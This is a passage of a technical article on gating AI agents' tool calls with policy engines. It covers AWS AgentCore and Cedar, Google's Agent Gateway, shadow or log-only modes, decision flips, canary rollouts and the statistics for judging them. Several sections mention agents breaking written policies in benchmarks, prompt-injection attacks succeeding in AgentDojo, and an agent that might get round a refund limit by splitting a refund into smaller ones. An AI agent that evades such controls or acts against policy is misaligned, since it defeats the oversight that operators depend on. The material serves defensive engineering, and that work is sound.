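The first translation gets "or less" right, unlike the handwritten example. Another is harder to judge: the bank limits the agent to three refund *attempts* per account per hour, and the generated rule counts request events. AWS says these include refunds that the engine denied, but according to its guide to temporal rules, a denied call leaves no request event. If the guide is correct, the rule is valid but doesn't count denied attempts, so it doesn't do what the document says. A team could test whether denied attempts count by sending a few refunds that the engine will deny and then some that it should allow.

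It is also useful that the service sets some rules aside, because the bank then knows that those rules need some other control. For example, the service won't translate a ban on weekend wire transfers, because Dogwood can't test the day of the week. It also won't translate a daily cap across all of a customer's sessions. Without this step, the model might produce a rule that passes validation but enforces something other than what the bank asked for.

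AWS says that validation doesn't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant. AWS returns each rule next to its source sentence so that a person can compare the two, and it publishes no accuracy figures.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to settle the meaning earlier. Their system looks for ambiguities in a request and asks the user about them. A model then writes the policy as Python code, along with a contract that states what must be true before and after the code runs. The system generates tests, and a program verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract. If the proof fails, the system returns the verifier's counterexample to the model.

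However, models write both the code and the contract from the same request. If they read "$500 or less" as "under $500" both times, the proof will succeed even though the rule is wrong. Only the user's answers add new information, and when no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.

Amazon's ARc, a system that checks a model's answers against a written policy, has a similar but optional step in which domain experts can resolve ambiguities in the source document (*A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*). AWS advertises up to 99% accuracy for its Automated Reasoning checks, which do the same kind of work. *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits that figure to unambiguous translations, so it doesn't cover the sentences most likely to cause trouble. In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock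 Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that use customers' own tests to improve a policy and treat faulty rules and ambiguous language as separate problems.

### What goes wrong when a model writes the rules

*NOMOS* has the most detailed public figures on faulty translations. Its developers work at Corners, which has published the rules and results but not the code. Their system splits a policy into clauses and has a model propose rules for each one. The model chooses conditions, such as "the user hasn't confirmed", from a fixed list that people prepared, and decides which tools each condition should guard. The system runs this step five times and keeps the rules that most runs agree on.

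Because the list is fixed, ordinary software can check each proposed rule without a solver. It needs to know which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. The checks found several kinds of defect:

- A rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. No conversation could have got past it.
- A rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look anything up, such as a flight's status.
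- Some rules read an argument that the tool didn't have.
- Some required a step that no tool in the system could perform.

The developers tested the rules on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that comes with written policies. The agent used a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model, which also wrote the rules.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules, from five runs | 79 | 53 |
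| Defective proposals, repaired or rejected | 29 | 7 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |
| Changes that violated the policy, no rules enforced | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Changes that violated the policy, rules enforced | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, no rules enforced | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed, rules enforced | 47.6% | 50.2% |

Most of the drop from 79 proposals to 10 rules comes from merging duplicates. To measure what the checks contribute, the developers switched them all off for a separate batch of proposals. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have refused every call in the airline system.

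Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant on its own, but the airline agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row. It also made fewer changes to bookings, 116 compared with 353, because the rules blocked 226 attempts.

The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy. The policy requires the agent to get a "yes" before changing a booking, but doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. The developers' main figures assume it can't, which puts the airline agent's violation rate without rules at 66.3%. If it can, the rate is 36.8%. The rules help under either reading, but a rule has to encode one of them, and the policy's owner should choose which.

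Some clauses never became rules. The model proposed rules for 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke two clauses that no rule covered. Formal analysis can't find such a gap because it examines only the finished rules. Somebody has to check the policy document to make sure each clause has a rule or a reason for not having one.

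Automatic repairs can also change what a rule does. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one forbid rule checked an argument called `recipient`, which most of the tools it guarded didn't have, so it never blocked those tools. With that rule set, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. The software replaced the condition with a broader one that covered any channel, person or web address the user hadn't named. No attacks succeeded after that, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. A team that accepts such a repair should rerun its tests and its replay, as it would for any other edit.

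One faulty airline rule initially passed every check. The policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those customers upgrade their cabin on the same flights. The rule blocked both because the same tool handles both. The developers found at least four wrong refusals when they had another model review a sample and compared its objections with the policy. Their earlier comparison with handwritten rules had missed the problem because the person who wrote those rules had made the same mistake.

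## What does shadow mode show, and what does it miss?

The shop's new $200 limit can pass every test and still mishandle a request that nobody thought to test. In shadow mode, the engine evaluates the new rule on live requests and logs the result, but the gateway doesn't act on it. The shop can then find mistakes in the log instead of learning about them from customers whose refunds were wrongly refused.

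People who write rules for agents are especially likely to overlook a necessary call, because agents make calls that nobody asked for. In Google's tutorial *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, an agent's only job is to query a public data service. Its log shows that it also contacts three other services: the platform that hosts it and its model, a service that collects performance data, and one that looks up its cloud project. A rule that permitted only the public data service would cut the agent off from its own model. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity* lists missing permissions of this kind as a cause of agents failing at startup. One fix it suggests is to switch temporarily to a non-blocking mode and see which connections would fail.

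Shadow mode is older than AI agents. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs what it would have denied, either for the whole machine or for one type of program. A website can send browsers a report-only Content Security Policy, which lists the sources a page may load scripts from. The browser reports violations but still loads the scripts. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, has an audit mode that records violations of its security rules but lets the requests proceed. A Kubernetes "dry run" is different because it checks one change that an administrator submits, without saving it.

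### Comparing two engines on AWS's live requests

An AWS project shows how much shadowing can add to careful testing. AWS has an authorization engine, separate from Cedar, that decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 of its services and handles over a billion requests per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS replaced it with an engine written in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that code meets a formal specification. The new engine had to give the same answers as the old one, even in undocumented cases.

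The team proved 52 properties of the specification and proved that the code met it. It also ran the old engine's unit tests and compared the two engines on generated requests. Then it ran the new engine in shadow mode throughout 2023, while the old one still made the decisions. The team compared the engines on 0.1% of requests at first and raised the share to 100% as disagreements became rarer. This comparison exposed seven mismatches, and the team went through eight versions of the engine.

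One mismatch appeared on some live requests because the new engine dropped milliseconds from dates and times, while the old engine kept them. Dropping them made the proofs simpler and seemed safe, since a policy change can take seconds to spread through the cloud. Other mismatches involved wildcards and Unicode text. All seven came from errors or gaps in the specification. The proofs could show only that the code matched the specification, so live requests were needed to find where the specification differed from the old engine.

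The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests per second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024, ran the old one in shadow for another month and found no differences.

The shop's log will be harder to interpret than AWS's. AWS wanted the two engines to agree, so every difference was a fault to investigate. The shop is changing its rule on purpose and expects to see refunds between $200 and $500 in the log, so somebody has to judge whether the shop wants to refuse them.

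### Two switches in AgentCore

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two AgentCore settings that can each be set to `LOG_ONLY`. Each rule is set to either `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`. The shop sets the engine as a whole to either `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY` when it attaches the engine to a gateway.

| | Rule is `ACTIVE` | Rule is `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| Engine is in `ENFORCE` | AgentCore enforces the rule | AgentCore logs the rule's result and still enforces the active rules |
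| Engine is in `LOG_ONLY` | AgentCore logs the decision and blocks nothing | AgentCore logs the rule's result and blocks nothing |

For each request, AgentCore's engine computes a decision from the active rules alone and reports on the shadowed rules separately. The gateway then carries out that decision if the engine is in `ENFORCE` mode and ignores it otherwise.

The rule setting is useful for trying one new rule alongside others that already work. The engine setting suits a gateway that has never enforced any rules, and AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends starting with the engine setting to avoid unintended denials.

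The settings are easy to get wrong. A new rule is `ACTIVE` by default, so a script that omits this setting puts the rule into force within seconds. Listed rules also have a separate "status" field, which is `ACTIVE` even for the shadowed rule in AWS's example. There it evidently means only that the rule exists and runs. AWS's sample command for creating a shadowed rule also includes `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, so a team that copies it loses the protection of AgentCore's semantic validation.

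AWS guarantees that a shadowed rule never changes a decision, but a slow classifier in one could presumably still delay responses to every customer, because the gateway finishes evaluating shadowed rules before it responds. The rule that took down Cloudflare's network in 2019 was also in a non-blocking mode.

### What counts as a decision flip

AWS publishes two main counts for each shadowed rule. `LogOnlyMatches` is the number of requests that satisfied the rule. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` is the number of decision flips, meaning requests whose outcome would have changed had the rule been active. Let *A* be the set of active rules, *r* a shadowed rule, and *D*(*A*, *q*) the decision that the rules in *A* give on request *q*. Then *r* flips *q* when

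*D*(*A* ∪ {*r*}, *q*) ≠ *D*(*A*, *q*).

Under Cedar's decision procedure, a matching rule causes a flip in only two of six cases:

| Decision by the active rules | A shadowed permit matches | A shadowed forbid matches |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No flip | Flip to deny |
| Deny, because no permit matches | Flip to allow | No flip |
| Deny, because a forbid matches | No flip | No flip |

AWS calls flips the key signal for promoting a rule, and says that if flips stay at zero, promoting the rule won't block current traffic. But when the new rule is a permit, each flip is a call that the gateway would start to allow. Someone has to check whether those calls are dangerous, just as they check whether a forbid rule's flips would cause inconvenience.

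To preview its lower limit, the shop should shadow a forbid on refunds over $200. The flips would then be the refunds that the shop pays now and would stop paying. An easy mistake is to shadow a copy of the existing permit with 500 changed to 200. That copy would match many requests but produce no flips, because the active permit already allows every refund under $200. If the shop concluded from this that the change was safe and replaced the old permit with the copy, it would start refusing all refunds between $200 and $500.

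The shop should read matches and flips together. If the forbid has no matches, either no customer asked for more than $200 or the rule is broken. Cedar skips a rule that raises an error, so a forbid that reads a missing field probably leaves no match. If the forbid has matches but no flips, the active rules already refuse those calls. The shop pays refunds of $300 every day, so a count of zero is a warning for this rule, although the shop would hope for zero from a rule against a rare attack.

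### Rules tested one at a time

To find which decisions a shadowed rule would flip, AgentCore evaluates it with the active rules and leaves out all other shadowed rules. It follows from Cedar's decision procedure that two rules can each look fine in the log but conflict once both are active. AWS documents the exclusion but doesn't include this consequence in its list of the mode's limitations.

Suppose the shop's only active permit covers refunds under $500. In shadow mode, the support team tests a permit for manager-approved refunds of up to $2,000, and the finance team tests a forbid on any refund over $1,000. In a month, the agent attempts 40 manager-approved refunds between $500 and $2,000, 15 of them over $1,000.

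The permit has 40 flips, so the support team expects 40 more customers a month to get refunds. The forbid has no flips because the active rules already refuse everything over $1,000. The finance team therefore expects it to change nothing. If the shop promotes both rules together, the forbid blocks the 15 largest refunds and only 25 go through. The shop can find the conflict by promoting one rule and keeping the other in shadow mode. For example, once the permit is active, the forbid shows flips on refunds over $1,000.

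Shadowing also can't preview the removal of an active forbid. Suppose the shop wants to drop its 90-day limit and shadows a permit for older orders. Neither that permit nor any other added rule can change the decision on those orders, because the active forbid overrides every permit.

The shop could move the forbid into log-only mode, which AWS allows. The log would then show how many refunds the forbid would have blocked, but the shop would already have paid them. To preview the removal safely, the shop has to evaluate a complete copy of its rules, without the forbid, alongside the rules in force. This is closer to what AWS did with its two engines. Cedar is open source, so the shop could run the copy on its own machines, or it could replay last month's requests if the log is good enough.

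### How much zero flips can prove

Suppose a shadowed forbid has no flips in 30,000 calls. If each call independently has a probability *p* of causing a flip, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 calls, it means the true rate could still be close to 1 in 10,000. If the agent makes a million calls a month, the policy could unexpectedly refuse up to about 100 of them.

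The shop should count only the calls that the rule could affect. If 29,400 of the 30,000 calls looked up a delivery status and 600 asked for a refund, a refund rule could have changed the decision on only those 600, so the limit is 1 in 200.

Calls in the same conversation also tend to resemble each other. If the 30,000 calls came from 3,000 conversations of ten calls each, they might provide as little evidence as 3,000 independent calls, and the limit would be closer to 1 in 1,000. Two quiet weeks in October also can't show how the rule will treat the returns that arrive after Christmas, and no formula corrects for such differences between periods.

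By the rule of three, AWS's 10¹⁵ matching decisions are still consistent with the two engines disagreeing as often as about once every four days at a billion requests per second. The extra month with the old engine in shadow makes even that rate unlikely.

These limits hold only if the engine finished every evaluation. AWS warns that the engine sometimes completes only part of a shadow evaluation, so the log may lack some matches and flips. AWS counts these requests in a third metric, `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, and suggests an alarm for a sustained rate of them. If 150 of 30,000 calls have incomplete evaluations, the log could be missing up to 150 flips, or 1 in 200 calls. The incomplete evaluations may also be unrepresentative. For example, if very long prompts make a classifier time out, the log will have the least data on the prompts most likely to cause trouble.

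### Choosing a threshold from logged scores

The shop can use shadow mode to choose the threshold for a rule that uses a classifier. AWS recommends starting with a value that seems reasonable, such as 0.7, and collecting scores for days or weeks. A team that has prompts labeled harmless or malicious can then calculate precision (the share of blocked prompts that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious prompts that the rule blocks) for each possible threshold. For teams without labels, AWS suggests reading samples with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and ambiguous scores (0.4 to 0.7).

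Here is how that might look for 100,000 prompts, with invented figures and bands that cover the whole range:

| Score for prompt injection | Prompts | Prompts that staff read | Malicious ones they found | Estimate for the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 900 | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Below 0.4 | 99,000 | 300 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to about 990 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the rule would block 100 prompts, 60 of them attacks. With a threshold of 0.4, it would block 1,000, about 90 of them attacks. Lowering the threshold would stop about 30 more attacks but also block about 870 more harmless prompts. The shop can weigh this trade-off with some confidence because its staff read a large share of these prompts.

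The sample shows much less about the attacks that the rule would miss. None of the 300 prompts sampled from the bottom band were malicious, but by the rule of three, up to about 1% of the band, or 990 prompts, could be. Recall at a threshold of 0.4 could therefore be anything from 8% to 100%. To measure it, the shop needs to run a collection of known attacks through the classifier.

That collection is a poor guide to precision, because precision depends on how common attacks are. Only about 16% of the earlier classifier's blocks were right on the shop's live prompts, where attacks are rare, but its precision would be 99.5% on a test set that is half attacks. So it makes sense to estimate precision from the live log and recall from the known attacks.

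AWS's instructions describe the logged score in one passage as belonging to a rule that matched, but in another the rule emits a score for every request. If only matches produce scores, a rule shadowed at 0.7 will log nothing for prompts that score lower, so the shop will have no low scores to sample. The shop can avoid this problem by shadowing another copy of the rule with a threshold near zero. Since shadowed rules don't affect each other, it can also shadow copies at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and compare the decisions each would change, though each copy may add a call to the classifier.

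The second trap is that AWS's sample command for promoting the rule also lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. Prompts that score between the two values never appeared as flips, so the team would be enforcing a rule it hadn't shadowed. It would be safer to change the threshold first and watch the new version in shadow mode for a while before promoting the rule.

### Google's dry run

On Google's Agent Gateway, a request may have to pass several controls, and each has its own non-blocking setting. Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* and *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describe the first and last of these:

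| Control | What it decides | Non-blocking setting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP) | Whether this agent may reach this service or tool | Audit-only, or `DRY_RUN` |
| Semantic governance | Whether a tool call obeys rules in plain English | `DRY_RUN` |
| Model Armor | Whether text contains an attack, harmful content or sensitive data | A template that only inspects and logs |

Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* points to a way to combine violations from all three controls, and from VPC Service Controls, which guard the boundary around a company's cloud services, in one "would have been blocked" report. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends checking this report before enforcing anything. The report gives a broader view than AgentCore's flips, which cover only the rules in one engine. But it may count some calls more than once, because in shadow mode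 a call that IAP would have stopped still goes on to the other controls.

Google's dry run for semantic governance works like AgentCore's engine setting. It applies to the whole extension that connects the gateway to the judge, and while it is on, Google Cloud lets every tool call through regardless of the verdict. A team that turns on dry run to test an eleventh English rule therefore stops enforcing its existing ten. The log includes the judge's reason for each verdict, so a reviewer can see why a refund would have been blocked. However, the judge's verdicts on the same call can vary, so a borderline call that it approves in dry run may still be blocked under enforcement.

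Google's tutorial shows how a dry-run log can mislead. The tutorial lists each service that the agent contacted and the result. Every result is `ALLOWED`, even for the three services that the agent had no permission to use until a later step. The result evidently records what the gateway did, so a developer who searched that column for denials would wrongly conclude that no permission was missing. To find missing permissions, a developer has to query the dry-run violations.

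When the tutorial turns on enforcement, it also switches the gateway from failing open to failing closed if IAP doesn't respond within a second. A brief IAP outage that would go unnoticed in the dry run would therefore stop the agent under enforcement. Google's setup guide configures the gateway to fail closed in both modes. This avoids the surprise, but presumably lets an IAP outage block traffic even during a dry run.

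### After the first flip, the log describes a different conversation

A shadow mode log can't show what an agent would do after a refusal, because shadow mode doesn't refuse anything. Suppose a customer asks for a $350 refund while the shop is running its $200 refund limit in shadow mode. The agent requests the refund, the log records that the limit would have blocked it, the shop pays, and the customer leaves. If the limit had been enforced, the policy engine would have refused the request and the conversation would have continued. The agent might then have tried two refunds of $175, passed the customer to a person, or given up.

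The problem follows from how agents work, though AWS's documentation doesn't discuss it. Up to the first flip, the customer, the model and the tools have behaved as they would have under enforcement, so the share of conversations with at least one flip is a fair estimate of how many the new rule would disturb. After the first flip, one can only guess how the conversation would have gone under enforcement. SELinux's permissive mode has the same limitation, because a program that keeps running after a denial goes on to trigger others that it would never have reached in enforcing mode.

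Google's tutorial gives a small example of how a real refusal can affect an agent's work. With the rules enforced, the agent tries to use a forbidden tool. The log shows two refusals of the same call, possibly because the agent tried again, and the customer gets an incomplete answer. In a dry run, the call would have gone through.

Even the period before the first flip can be misleading if the new rule blocks a tool altogether for some callers, because AgentCore hides tools that the engine would always deny to a caller. While the shop's forbid on the refund tool is in shadow, the tool stays on the list. Once the shop promotes the rule, the blocked callers' agent won't see the tool and may behave differently from its first step.

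Rules that count earlier calls have a further problem, because shadowing changes what they count. Suppose the shop shadows a cap of $1,000 in refunds per session, and a customer asks for four refunds:

| Refund | Session total in shadow mode | Shadowed cap | Session total under enforcement | Enforced cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | No flip | $400 | Allow |
| $400 | $800 | No flip | $800 | Allow |
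| $400 | $1,200 | Flip | $1,200 | Deny |
| $150 | $1,350 | Flip | $950 | Allow |

In shadow mode, the shop pays the third refund, so it counts toward the total when the fourth arrives. Under enforcement, the engine denies the third refund and, according to AWS's guide to temporal rules, leaves it out of the history, so the fourth fits under the cap. The shadow log shows two flips, but enforcement would have blocked only one refund, so the shop would overestimate how often its cap blocks refunds. This table also assumes that the customer would have asked for the same four refunds either way.

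### A shadowed rule protects nobody

While the shop tests its new limit in shadow mode, fraudsters can still collect $400 at a time, because the gateway pays each refund and only records that the new rule would have stopped it.

Putting the whole engine in log-only mode is more dangerous than shadowing a single rule, because it disables every rule on the gateway. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested log-only mode on the preview version in December 2025. Kanno requested refunds of $500 and $2,000 against a limit of $1,000. Both succeeded, and the gateway's ordinary logs did not show that the second one broke a rule. The denial appeared only in the traces, which record each step of a request and which Kanno had to switch on beforehand.

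AWS now publishes metrics for shadowed rules too, but it's still easy to overlook an engine left in log-only mode. If somebody switches the mode to investigate a complaint and forgets to switch it back, the list of rules will still show every rule as `ACTIVE`, because the engine's mode is part of the gateway's configuration. The daily test refund on a dummy order would reveal the problem, because it would succeed instead of being blocked.

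Shadow mode's delay is usually worth accepting, but not during an active attack. Suppose fraudsters are collecting 50 refunds of $400 a day, and the new limit would stop them. Two weeks in shadow mode would cost the shop $280,000. If a wrong refusal costs $4 in staff time and goodwill, as in the earlier example, the shop would have to refuse 5,000 honest refunds a day before the rule cost as much as the fraud. The shop can also correct a wrong refusal the next day. It should therefore run only the checks that take minutes, then enforce the limit at once and monitor refusals as they happen.

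This argument is weaker when a wrong refusal does lasting harm. If an agent orders urgent medicine for patients, the operator can't make up for a refused order by approving it a day later. Even then, the operator can enforce a narrow rule against the attack and keep the broader one in shadow mode.

The shop could enforce one forbid rule on refunds over $350, which would stop the $400 claims immediately, and run another in shadow mode on refunds over $200. If the fraudsters notice and start claiming $340, the second rule's flips will rise within hours.

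## How is a rule change moved from shadow mode to full enforcement?

Once the shop trusts the shadow log for its $200 limit, it can enforce the limit for a few customers and then add more in steps. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses "canary" for the part of a service that receives a change and "control" for the rest. The team compares the two before extending the change.

Shadow mode doesn't refuse any requests, so the canary is also the shop's first chance to see whether its agent gets around a refusal, for example by splitting a $350 refund into two smaller ones.

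There is little evidence on how much harm staging prevents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is Waze's own estimate for ordinary software rather than rules for AI agents.

### What to stage

A team can divide its traffic in several ways:

| Unit | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
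| Tool | Refunds first, address changes later | The other tools remain untested |
| Agent | The chat agent before the phone agent | Callers may behave differently from people who type |
| Tenant (a client company on a shared platform) | One small client first | Clients differ in size and habits |
| Gateway | One of the shop's two gateways | A broken rule affects everything behind it |
| Region | Ireland before Germany | Regions differ in customers and busy hours |
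| Share of sessions | 1% of customers, chosen at random | The shop has to build a way to split them |

A random share gives the fairest comparison because the two groups differ only by chance. The other units are often easier to set up. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* describes rolling out rules for cloud resources by region. A team first applies the rule without enforcement in the least critical tier. It then turns on enforcement in one region, runs automated tests to confirm the rule works, and adds more regions.

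AgentCore has no setting for enforcing a rule on only a percentage of traffic. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends first sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version of an agent, using a feature that splits traffic between versions. To stage a rule this way, the shop would have to connect each version to its own gateway.

The shop could instead treat membership of the canary as another attribute. If its application issues the token for each session, it can add a claim called `rollout`:

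```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("rollout") &&
  principal.getTag("rollout") == "canary" &&
  context.input.refundAmount > 200
};
```

The old permit for refunds under $500 stays in place. The application widens the rollout by giving the claim to more customers, without changing the rule. A session without the claim keeps the old limit, so the shop has to delete the two `rollout` lines at the end. The formal comparison should then return "less permissive", because the rule now also covers callers who lack the claim.

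### One rule version per session

AWS applies a promoted rule within seconds, so the rule can take effect in the middle of a conversation. Suppose the agent tells a customer that her $350 refund is approved and asks her to confirm the card. If the new limit takes effect before she answers, the engine blocks a refund that the agent has already promised. Her session also can't be used as evidence about either limit, because it ran partly under each.

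Google similarly advises that when a system processes a job in several steps, the same pool of machines, canary or control, should handle every step. For the refund agent, this means choosing the rule version when the session starts and keeping it until the session ends.

Assigning versions by customer is even better. If each new chat gets a random version, a customer whose $350 refund fails can open another chat and probably get the old limit. Fraudsters would soon learn to do this. The application can compute the group from the customer number, so that each customer always stays in the same group.

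Emergency rules are an exception because they must also reach open sessions. Rules about earlier calls are another exception because AgentCore ends every active session when such a rule changes.

### Stages and conditions

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes four phases for introducing a rule-based governor for company agents. The team first logs actions, then computes decisions in shadow mode, then enforces narrow rules for kinds of action it understands well. In the fourth phase, it broadens enforcement, but only once it understands the differences in decisions, the load on human reviewers and the handling of incidents.

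The shop's plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Main measures | Advance if | Hold if | Revert if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers, 5 days | Engine errors, latency, denials | No errors, and denials match the shadow log's forecast | Denials exceed the forecast | Refund calls cause errors, or denials reach twice the forecast |
| 10%, 1 week | Task completion, appeals | Completion is within 1 point of the control, and staff overturn under 5% of denials | Completion is 1 to 3 points lower, or staff overturn 5–15% | Either figure is worse |
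| 50%, 3 days | Staff workload, latency under load | Staff clear appeals the same day | The queue grows | Calls time out, or staff can't keep up |
| 100% | All of these, plus the daily test refund | – | – | Any earlier condition for reverting occurs |

An appeal here is a customer's request for a person to reconsider a denial. Appeals can take days to arrive, so a stage that lasts an afternoon will miss most of them. The measures from the early stages continue through the later ones.

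The shop lowered the limit to refuse more refunds, so a rise in denials is expected. The shop can check the size of the rise against the forecast from the shadow log. If the forecast was that 0.7% of calls would be refused and the canary refuses 1%, the agent may be repeating refused calls. Counting refused customers as well as refused calls would show whether it is.

Google advises choosing at most about a dozen measures and running one canary at a time, since the effects of overlapping canaries are hard to tell apart. It also warns against comparing the week before a change with the week after. Refund requests vary with weekends and sales, so comparing with a control group over the same period is more reliable.

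According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone explicitly authorized to stop it. Otherwise, a person who notices a problem overnight may have to find a manager before the canary can be stopped. The paper is about agents that propose changes to themselves, but a team that edits its own rules needs both safeguards just as much.

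### How long the first stage has to last

Suppose the agent makes 200,000 calls a day, and the first stage covers 1% of them, or 2,000. The engine normally denies 0.5% of calls, and the shop wants to notice if the new limit raises that rate to 1%.

With a 5% significance level, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the rule has no effect. With 80% power, it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the number of calls needed in each is roughly

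*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With *p*₁ = 0.005 and *p*₂ = 0.01, each group needs about 4,700 calls. At 2,000 calls a day, the first stage has to run for over two days.

Two things change this figure. The control group is really 99 times the size of the canary, and if the shop uses all of it, the canary needs only about 2,000 calls. But the formula also assumes that calls are independent, and calls in one session tend to succeed or fail together. If sessions contain *m* calls with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the shop needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many calls. With ten calls per session and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many:

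| Comparison | Calls needed in the canary | Time at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, independent calls | 4,700 | 2.3 days |
| All other traffic as the control, independent calls | 2,000 | 1 day |
| Equal groups, calls correlated within sessions | 8,900 | 4.5 days |

Five days is therefore a sensible minimum, and a full week would also cover a weekend. The shop should decide in advance when it will run the test. If somebody checks every hour and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%. The shop can revert a rule that crashes the engine without a significance test.

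The shop also has to label each decision with its rule version so that it can compare denial rates between versions. If denials double in 1% of the traffic, the overall rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.505%, which is too small a change to notice on a graph.

### Loosening a rule needs different evidence

A limit that is too low soon draws complaints, but the mistakes that a higher limit lets through look like ordinary refunds.

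Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from $500 to $700, and 2% of calls are refunds. If one refund in 2,000 is now a $600 fraud that the old limit would have stopped, full enforcement costs the shop two such frauds a day, or over $400,000 a year. The 1% stage handles only 40 refunds a day, so there is a 76% chance that it includes no such fraud in two weeks. That figure assumes fraudsters arrive at random, and it would be higher if they waited until they heard that the limit had gone up.

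A small stage still limits losses to $28,000 a day, from 40 refunds of up to $700 each. But a clean result is weak evidence that the looser rule is safe. Google says its method of budgeting for canary failures covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks. A leak in the first stage affects fewer people, but the shop can't take the data back.

Changes that loosen a rule have to rely more on checks before release. The publishing system can use the verdict from the formal comparison to send "less permissive" changes straight to the rollout stages, and "more permissive" and "incomparable" ones to a reviewer who looks for ways to abuse them. This doesn't work for rules that depend on earlier calls, because the comparison doesn't cover them and a tighter limit can let other calls through.

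The shop can also start by requiring human approval. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that a shadow or approval-gated mode may be better than live execution for an agent that can modify records. For a month, the shop could send every refund request between $500 and $700 to a manager for approval before paying it. The managers' rejections would show how often the higher limit invites abuse.

If 120 refunds a day fall in that range and each takes five minutes to review, the managers spend ten hours a day on them. Because overloaded teams may bypass the gate or approve requests mechanically, *VeriWeave Govern* lists reviewer load and the share of unnecessary reviews among the things to monitor.

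Denials often create pressure to loosen a rule. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists a common mistake in which teams widen an agent's permissions after an access error without checking whether the access was legitimate, and then never revoke the added permissions. An agent that an attacker has taken over also produces access errors, and a team that resolves them by widening permissions gives the attacker access to what the rule was protecting.

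Allowlists that grow from live traffic need the same care. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks whether requests fit an agent's purpose. In shadow mode, the system observes live traffic, and legitimate requests that the original description missed are added to the allowlist. Each addition loosens the rule, so the result depends on how well the team identifies legitimate requests.

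### Trying real actions on a copy

GitHub's approach to agents that work on code offers another way to test a looser permission. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out four steps:

1. In report-only mode, the agent writes a report and changes nothing.
2. In staged mode, the software replaces each action with a preview of what the agent would have done.
3. In shadow evaluation, the agent really acts, but on a disposable copy.
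4. In production, the agent acts directly.

GitHub uses "staged" and "shadow" in unusual ways. Its staged mode previews the agent's actions rather than applying a change to a growing share of traffic, and its shadow evaluation carries out real writes on a copy. The preview shows whether the agent chose a sensible action, while the copy also shows whether permissions, duplicate handling and simultaneous writes work. A shop could run its $700 refund limit against a test payments account, where ten parallel refunds would reveal a faulty cap without paying out real money.

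A team can also use staged mode for just one type of action. In an example from GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent posts comments but only previews its pull requests (proposed code changes). Similarly, the refund agent could answer customers while a person carries out the refunds it proposes.

GitHub advises saving the agent's prediction at the moment of decision instead of reconstructing it from logs. It also recommends recording who made each later correction and whether that source is trustworthy. If an employee overturns a denial to end an unpleasant call, the shop shouldn't count the reversal as proof that the rule was wrong.

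### Rule versions and how they spread

The shop has to number the versions of its rules to know which limit applied to a customer. In Open Policy Agent, the engine that runs Rego, each version is a bundle. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes a bundle as a compressed file that contains rules and the data they use, such as a list of who has which role. It can include a revision label, such as the identifier of the matching entry in the team's code history. If the shop keeps its roles in the bundle, changing somebody's role also produces a new revision.

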